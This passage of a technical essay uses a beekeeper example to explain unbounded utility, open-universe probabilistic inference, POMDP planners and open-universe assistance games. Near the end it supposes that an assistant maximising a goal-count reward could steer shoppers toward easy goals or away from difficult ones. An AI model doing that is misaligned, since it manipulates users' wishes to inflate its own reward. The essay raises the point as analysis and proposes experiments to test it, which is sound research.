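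Using a prior with thinner tails changes the probabilities but not the total. If the probability of n colonies is proportional to 1/n³, the expected number is about 1.37, but if it is proportional to 1/n², the expected number is infinite. A thinner-tailed prior can still give every number a positive probability, but it does not guarantee that a number with a short description has a correspondingly high probability. De Blanc mentions the related option of excluding some computable environments altogether.

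Thin tails are reasonable when the keeper has evidence for them, such as a limited supply of forage. Otherwise they can make her too stubborn. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, the probability of exactly 100 colonies is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹². If an instrument that falsely reports 100 colonies only once in a million times reported 100, she would still be almost certain it was wrong. How thin the tails need to be also depends on her values. With probabilities proportional to 1/n³, the expected total is finite if each colony adds 1, but infinite if each pair of colonies does. It would be strange for her to revise her beliefs about how many colonies there are because she had started to care about pairs.

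Unbounded utility doesn't always make expected utility diverge, even with de Blanc's prior. De Blanc gives the example of a utility equal to the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's percepts. Percept sequences with high utility then need long programs, so they are correspondingly improbable. But no program can compute this utility, and it is hard to think of anyone whose preferences it describes.

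The mean rule needs neither a special prior nor an additional bound, as long as it assigns a value to a world with no colonies. Since health scores lie between 0 and 10, so does the mean of any finite number of them, and the expected mean is finite whatever the keeper believes about the number of colonies. This depends on the limit on each score. If an individual's welfare could be arbitrarily high, the expected mean could be infinite even in a world with only one individual. The keeper would also still have to accept what the rule implies about Euclid and about lives of torture.

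## What working systems with unknown objects have shown

The keeper can work out an expected value by hand when there are at most four wild colonies. But Russell's model of burglar alarms has more than 300 million possible worlds, and other models have infinitely many. No program can go through an infinite number of worlds, so BLOG's inference engine takes a sample of them.

### Sampling worlds of different sizes

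The engine uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that walks from one possible world to another, usually by changing one variable at a time. In the long run, the walk visits each world in proportion to its probability given the evidence. If 40% of the steps are in worlds with two colonies, the probability of two colonies is about 0.4. The average of a value function over the visited worlds estimates its expected value.

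In an open universe, unlike one with a fixed list of objects, changing one variable may change which others exist. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a radar that detects an aircraft of unknown type. A helicopter has a rotor length, which affects whether the radar signal contains a pattern called a blade flash. A plane has no rotor length but may also produce a flash. To move from a world with a plane to one with a helicopter, the sampler has to add a variable for rotor length, then drop it when moving back.

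Milch and Russell had already shown that the sampler needs only partial worlds, which contain the evidence, the question and whatever variables these depend on. To interpret two photographs of bees, it needs the colours of the colonies in the photographs but not those of the other colonies in the woods. If the keeper asks for the total health of all colonies, however, the sampler has to include every colony, because the total depends on all of them.

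BLOG's original sampler picks a variable at random, draws a new value for it from its distribution given its causes, and then accepts or rejects the new world depending on how well it fits the evidence. Suppose the radar shows a flash, which a helicopter with a long rotor produces with a probability of 0.8 and a plane with a probability of 0.1. For a move from the plane to this helicopter, the sampler computes

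1/2 × 0.8/0.1 = 4.

Since this is more than 1, the sampler always accepts the move. For the reverse move it computes 2 × 0.1/0.8 = 1/4, so it accepts a quarter of the time. The factors of 1/2 and 2 are needed because the sampler can pick from two variables in the helicopter's world but only one in the plane's. Without these factors, the sampler would visit the helicopter's world twice as often as it should, relative to the plane's.

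This sampler wastes most of its moves when a variable has many possible values and the evidence rules out most of them. Suppose a hive could hold anything from 0 to 60,000 bees, and its scales show that it holds 20,000, give or take 200. Only about one proposal in 150 falls in this range. Gibbs sampling never rejects a move, because it weights every possible value by how well it fits both the variable's causes and its effects, then draws from the weighted values. But an ordinary Gibbs sampler can't compute the weight for "helicopter" when the current world has no variable for rotor length.

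One known fix adds the missing variables before the move. This fails in the radar example because the sampler would have to choose a rotor length while the aircraft is still a plane. The only possible value at that point is "null", which no helicopter can have, so the sampler can never switch from plane to helicopter. In another of Arora and colleagues' examples, the fix would have to add infinitely many variables.

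Arora and colleagues instead remove variables before adding any:

1. The sampler keeps only a core of variables that will exist whatever new value it chooses.
2. For each alternative value, it builds a world around this core and draws the missing variables with the new value already in place. The rotor gets its length in a world where the aircraft is a helicopter.
3. It weighs the resulting worlds against the current one and moves to one of them at random, in proportion to the weights.

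The paper proves the method correct and reports very large speedups over BLOG's earlier methods on several test models. The method requires the variable being changed to have finitely many values, so it doesn't directly cover the number of colonies if that number has no upper limit.

Sampling can also hide an infinite expected value. In the earlier example where the number of colonies is a power of two with no upper limit, the average of any finite sample is finite. It is typically around 10 for a thousand draws and around 20 for a million. A keeper who ran her program only once might mistake the result for a sound estimate.

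### Proofs instead of samples

Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, prove bounds on probabilities and expected values without sampling. Their method starts from general statements, such as "every colony has an expected health of at least 3". To test whether a claim follows from these statements, it adds the opposite of the claim and looks for a contradiction. A contradiction is an algebraic combination of the statements that simplifies to −1, even though its expected value couldn't be negative if they were all true. Some of its terms are squares of other expressions, which are never negative.

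In one example, if x, y and z are in a love triangle, then x and y are at war with a probability of at least 0.75. Everyone except Mark Antony and Cleopatra is certainly in a love triangle with them. Each of these people, including those nobody has listed, is therefore at war with Antony with a probability of at least 0.75.

The method represents unlisted individuals by a few interchangeable stand-ins. Let k be the largest number of variables in any one statement (three in the example, because of x, y and z), and let c be the number of named individuals. The method adds k stand-ins, so each statement can be filled in at most (c + k)ᵏ ways. With 100 named colonies, that is 10,404 ways for k = 2 and about 1.1 million for k = 3. Ge and colleagues prove that the running time is polynomial in the number of named individuals, the number of statements and the number of relations in each statement.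 This holds only if k and the degree of the proof, which limits how many terms the proof may multiply together, are fixed.

They also claim that k stand-ins are always enough to find any contradiction that a proof of the same degree could find among infinitely many individuals. This appears too strong. Suppose every colony is dark with a probability of at least 1/2, and no two colonies are both dark. Neither statement has more than two variables, so the method uses two stand-ins. It finds no contradiction, because a coin toss could decide which of the two is dark. But three colonies would make the statements inconsistent, because their probabilities would have to add up to at least 3/2, and they can't add up to more than 1 if at most one colony is dark. The method would find this contradiction with three stand-ins, but it would need eleven if the probability were 1/10. The contradictions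 it finds are real, but it may miss some that depend on how many objects there are.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Nobody knows in advance what degree a proof will need, and the size of the problem grows exponentially with the degree. The method also can't represent independence. Suppose the colony in the oak and the colony in the chapel are each dark with probability 1/2. If their colours are independent, both are dark with probability 1/4, but the method can conclude only that this probability is between 0 and 1/2.

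The keeper also couldn't define the total health of an unlimited number of colonies, because each statement contains finitely many terms. She could still put a bound on each colony's health, or on the sum for the three she has named.

### Acting on an object without knowing which it is

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model for choosing actions when the state of the world is hidden. The agent maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it after each observation. It chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward. *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) extends a probabilistic programming language to define POMDPs in which the existence and identity of objects are uncertain.

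Adding actions to such a language is harder than it seems, because the language can describe objects that the agent can't pick out. Suppose one wild colony lives in the oak and another in the ash. One is weak and the other strong, but the keeper doesn't know which is which. Feeding the weak colony adds 2 points of health, feeding the strong one adds nothing, and looking into a tree carries a penalty equivalent to 0.5 points.

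The phrase "the weakest wild colony" refers to a colony in every possible world. If a planner could use this phrase in an action, it would tell the keeper to feed the weakest colony at once and gain 2 points. She can't do this because she doesn't know which tree to go to. She gains 1 point on average if she picks a tree at random, and 1.5 if she looks first. The faulty model therefore overestimates her gain and makes looking seem unnecessary.

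Srivastava and colleagues define the language's semantics so that the resulting POMDP is provably consistent with what the agent's sensors and actuators can do. Their planner can handle a problem that earlier systems could neither represent nor solve, in which an agent sees a new object and picks it up. Seeing the object gives the agent a way to refer to it, much as a radar observation introduces the name "Blip1". The planner uses a variant of point-based value iteration, which works out good actions for only a selection of beliefs because there are too many to cover.

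An agent can also learn how to update its beliefs about what exists. Vien and Toussaint (2014) prove in *Model-Based Relational RL When Object Existence is Partially Observable* that the rules their system learns approximate the exact belief updates of a POMDP.

A more recent robot planner, *Seeing is Believing* (2025), plans over objects that the robot conjectures to exist. A statement about them can be true, false or unknown, and the robot reaches its goal when a logical formula is true in its final belief. This is close to defining values over percepts, since a false belief could satisfy the formula. The planner's simplified model rules out false beliefs by assuming that every observation is correct. Even then, a goal such as "every cup is in the sink" would cover only the cups that the robot conjectures.

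### Finding objects in a kitchen

A household robot may not even know what kinds of object to look for. Tang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Tru-POMDP*, use a large language model to guess. Their robot gets a vague instruction, such as "prepare the kitchen for a party", and can see only what is on open surfaces or in open containers. The language model then makes guesses at three levels:

- which objects the person might want
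- where each of these objects should go
- where the ones the robot can't see might be now

Each path through this tree of guesses gives one hypothesis about the kitchen and the goal. Its weight is the product of the language model's confidence scores along the path, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. If the robot opens a drawer and finds no cups, it discards every hypothesis that put cups there. When the remaining weight falls below a threshold, such as 0.3, the robot asks the language model for new hypotheses. If the old ones have a weight of 0.2, for example, the new ones share the other 0.8. The robot can add new objects to its belief this way at any time.

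The set of available actions changes with the robot's belief. The robot can open any closed container, pick up a relevant object that it sees, or put down what it is holding. It may open a drawer because it suspects a cup is inside, but it can't choose to pick up the cup before seeing it.

Tang and colleagues tested the planner in five simulated kitchens. Each had up to 20 objects and up to 40 surfaces and containers, of which up to 29 were closed at the start. The 300 tasks were divided equally into easy tasks with two target objects, medium tasks with three and hard tasks with four to eight. The robot had at most 25, 30 or 35 steps, depending on the difficulty, and ten minutes of planning time. Every method used the same language model, GPT-4.1.

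Tru-POMDP had a higher success rate than the other methods. ReAct and Reflexion, two planners that let the language model choose each action directly, succeeded in fewer than 20% of tasks with three or more unknown target objects. With more detailed prompts, they reached about 40%. LLM-MCTS, which combines a language model with tree search, ran out of time on every task. It also needs a list of objects in advance, so it could not have completed a task whose target wasn't on the list.

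Tang and colleagues also tested their planner with parts removed. Success rates and rewards were lowest when the language model was given the weighted hypotheses but chose the next action itself, without a search through possible futures. Generating new hypotheses at every step, instead of updating the old ones, made planning take up to three times as long. Prompting the language model for complete hypotheses all at once, instead of level by level, worked worse than relying on a single best guess.

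The tests may overstate the planner's performance, because a language model helped to generate the tasks and the objects were placed where common sense suggests. The planner's guesses could fit these kitchens better than a real one. The simulated robot also never misperceived an object or dropped one.

### A growing list of goals

The number of goals can be uncertain too. An assistance game is a model in which a person knows what they want and a robot has to infer it from what they do. In the usual version, the person's goal stays the same and comes from a set the designer specifies in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces open-universe assistance games, in which the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this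 to "vanilla cake for 12" and then add "no dairy".

Exact inference in such a game is intractable, so Ma and colleagues propose an approximate method called GOOD (for "goals from open-ended dialogue"). A language model generates candidate lists of goals that fit the conversation so far, removes unlikely lists and ranks the rest. It then chooses actions or a topic to ask about. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that it converges.

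In the simple version of the ranking, the language model picks the most likely list. In the probabilistic version, it compares lists in pairs and awards points for wins and losses. GOOD adds one point to each total to get α for wins and β for losses, and accepts a list as likely if α/(α + β) is at least 0.85 and the variance of the corresponding beta distribution is at most 0.02. A clear win earns two points, so a list with three clear wins and no losses has a mean of 7/8 = 0.875 and a variance of about 0.012, which meets both thresholds. With one clear loss, it would need eight clear wins.

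A test of the ranking alone used 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. When the candidates included rephrasings of the correct answer, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking the language model directly succeeded in 56% to 63% of cases. Ranking can't help much when the correct answer isn't among the candidates. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the success rate of pairwise comparison fell to 33%, and no other method did better than 37%.

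### Simulated users and human judges

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household tasks in a simulated home, writing Python functions and fixing problems in existing code. A language model played the user, following a written profile such as that of Zoe, a marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and wants to bake a light cake. The two baselines had no explicit list of goals. One received the full conversation and the other only a summary. Another language model scored the results.

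In each kind of task, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat the baselines, at a slightly higher cost per round. The differences were smaller for groceries, where many different carts can suit the same profile. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, but part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, which instructed the judge to mark down any system that displayed no goals.

Human judges rated some of the shopping carts and robot actions, using the same instructions as the language model. The table shows the average scores in per cent:

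| Test | Judge | Full conversation | GOOD, simple ranking | GOOD, comparison in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | People | 65.1 | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| Groceries | Language model | 76.2 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| Household robot | People | 43.8 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| Household robot | Language model | 29.1 | 48.1 | 75.9 |

People also preferred both versions of GOOD to the baseline, which is better evidence than the language model's scores alone. Ma and colleagues report correlations between the human and automatic scores of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. Calculating the correlations from just the three pairs of averages in each test gives exactly these values, and three points can easily lie close to a line by chance. For the robot, the language model's scores for the two versions of GOOD differed by almost 28 points, while people's scores differed by less than 2.

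### One goal or three

In Ma and colleagues' game, the reward is the number of active goals that the current state satisfies. This is the total rule applied to goals, with each goal scoring 0 or 1, so the reward depends on how one counts goals. The next example isn't in the paper, but it follows from the definition.

Suppose a shopper wants ingredients for a cake, which are flour, eggs and sugar, and also wants a birthday card. The shop has run out of sugar, and the shopper can afford either the card or the flour and eggs. The assistant could record the cake as one goal or as three:

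| Cart | Cake as one goal | Cake as three goals |
|---|---|---|
| Card only | 1 | 1 |
| Flour and eggs | 0 | 2 |

The assistant should buy the card if the cake counts as one goal, but flour and eggs if it counts as three, even though what the shopper wants hasn't changed and the shopper still can't bake a cake.

Taking the average doesn't help, because the ranking still changes with the description. Under the first description, the card satisfies 1/2 of the goals and the flour and eggs satisfy none, but under the second, the card satisfies 1/4 and the flour and eggs satisfy 2/4. The assistant could give each ingredient a weight of 1/3, so that the flour and eggs score 2/3 and the card is still better. But it would have to record that the three goals came from one, as the keeper records a colony's parent, and decide whether two thirds of the ingredients are worth anything to someone who wants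 a cake.

### Objects that an agent creates or destroys

All these systems deal with objects that exist whether or not the agent knows about them, or with goals that a user already has. Tru-POMDP's robot moves cups and snacks but never makes or destroys any. The robot in Ma and colleagues' tests can slice food, which turns one object into several, but the judges rate how well its actions suit the user, not how many slices it makes.

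Open-universe assistance games come closest to a case where an agent can create the objects its values apply to, because the assistant's questions may affect which goals the user has. Suppose a shopper wants cake ingredients and a card. Once the shopper has both, the reward is 2. If the assistant then suggests napkins and the shopper agrees and buys them, the reward rises to 3. An assistant that maximised this total would have an incentive to suggest easy goals. If the reward were an average instead, the assistant could raise it by talking the shopper out of difficult goals.

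The tests can't show whether this would happen. GOOD doesn't calculate the reward when it chooses actions, and the judges compare its results with a profile that stays fixed throughout the conversation. The simulated users also have instructions not to share their preferences too quickly, so they mostly reveal their goals gradually instead of changing them.

Experimenters could test this directly by putting an agent in charge of the keeper's valley and letting it split, combine, buy and sell colonies. Given the keeper's options, an agent that maximises the total should split colony 2, while one that maximises the mean should combine it with colony 3. The experimenters could then list one colony twice in the agent's records, tell the agent that both entries refer to the same hive, and see whether its choices change.
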